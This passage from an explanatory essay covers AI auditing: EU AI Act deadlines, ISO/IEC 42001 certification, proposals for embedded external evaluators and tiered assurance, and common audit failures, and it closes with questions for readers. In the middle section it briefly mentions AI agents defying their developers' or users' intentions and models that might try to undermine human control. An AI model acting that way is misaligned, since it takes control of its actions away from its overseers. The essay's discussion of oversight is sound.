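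These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

For most of the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, suppliers assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor, before putting the system on the market. Regulators can demand the documents later, but someone who reads that a benefits tool "complies with the AI Act" may be reading the supplier's own opinion.

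Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an organisation can pay an outside certification body to confirm that it has a management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments, assigned roles, internal audits and regular management reviews. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, within a scope the organisation proposes, and does not show that any particular model is accurate or safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had the certificate, and the three serving faults that made Claude worse began that August. The certifiers had not necessarily made a mistake, since they were not testing the quality of Claude's answers.

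### What the 2026 proposals add

The newer proposals try to involve outside reviewers earlier in development and more closely in daily work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't check the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning fits the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

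METR wants regular assessments of whole companies as well as models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which looked at the AI agents they use internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* covers another proposal, for companies to log every incident of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. That would help with the bias in databases built from press reports, provided someone outside the company could check the log.

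*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on a system and accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. At the highest, the checks run continuously and should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels would let readers quickly see how far to trust a clean result.

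Practice still lags behind these plans. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies do not make standard, verifiable safety claims, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without agreed criteria, METR's reviews are expert opinions more than audits. They can still be useful, but two equally careful experts might disagree, so readers need to see as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra's objection applies much less to the city's benefit tool, since anybody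 can check whether eligible people got their money by the day the rent was due.

### How audits go wrong

A narrow scope is the easiest fault in an audit to hide. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised an outside audit as showing that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness, but the audit had covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The city could likewise commission an audit of its model's accuracy and announce that auditors had approved its fraud system, even though they had never seen the review queue.

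Other audits only examine documents. If the city's procedures require caseworkers to check payslips before they uphold a flag, an auditor who only reads the procedures will record that the safeguard exists. Planted errors would show whether caseworkers do the check. Documents are still worth reading because they show what the organisation meant to do, and any difference between that and what it does is a finding.

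Who pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that instead assigned auditors to some plants at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most, and measuring smoke is simpler than auditing an AI company. But an industry body or regulator could copy the whole arrangement for AI audits.

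Finally, nobody may have to act on the findings, as with the impact ratios in New York. A rough formula shows how much this can cost:

share of faults repaired = share in scope × share of those found × share of those repaired

If the scope covers 60% of a system's faults, the auditor finds 70% of those, and the organisation repairs half of what the auditor finds, the audit removes 21% of the faults. Better tests that find 90% of the faults in scope would raise this to 27%. With the original tests, it would rise to 42% if the organisation repaired everything the auditor found.

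### Questions to ask about an audit report

A good report includes the answers to these questions. If it doesn't, the reader should ask the auditor and treat a refusal to answer as a gap in the evidence.

1. Who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could have ended the work early?
2. What claim did the auditor test, and did the criteria exist before the audit began?
3. Which parts of the system and which dates did the scope leave out, and who decided that?
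4. Which findings come from the auditor's own tests, and which from documents or interviews?
5. Did the auditor pick the sample, and could anybody have altered the records first?
6. Would the tests have given a different result if the system had been dangerous?
7. What could the client remove from the report, and do any conclusions depend on what it removed?
8. What has changed in the system since the auditor examined it?
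9. Who has to act on each finding, by what date, and who will check that they did?
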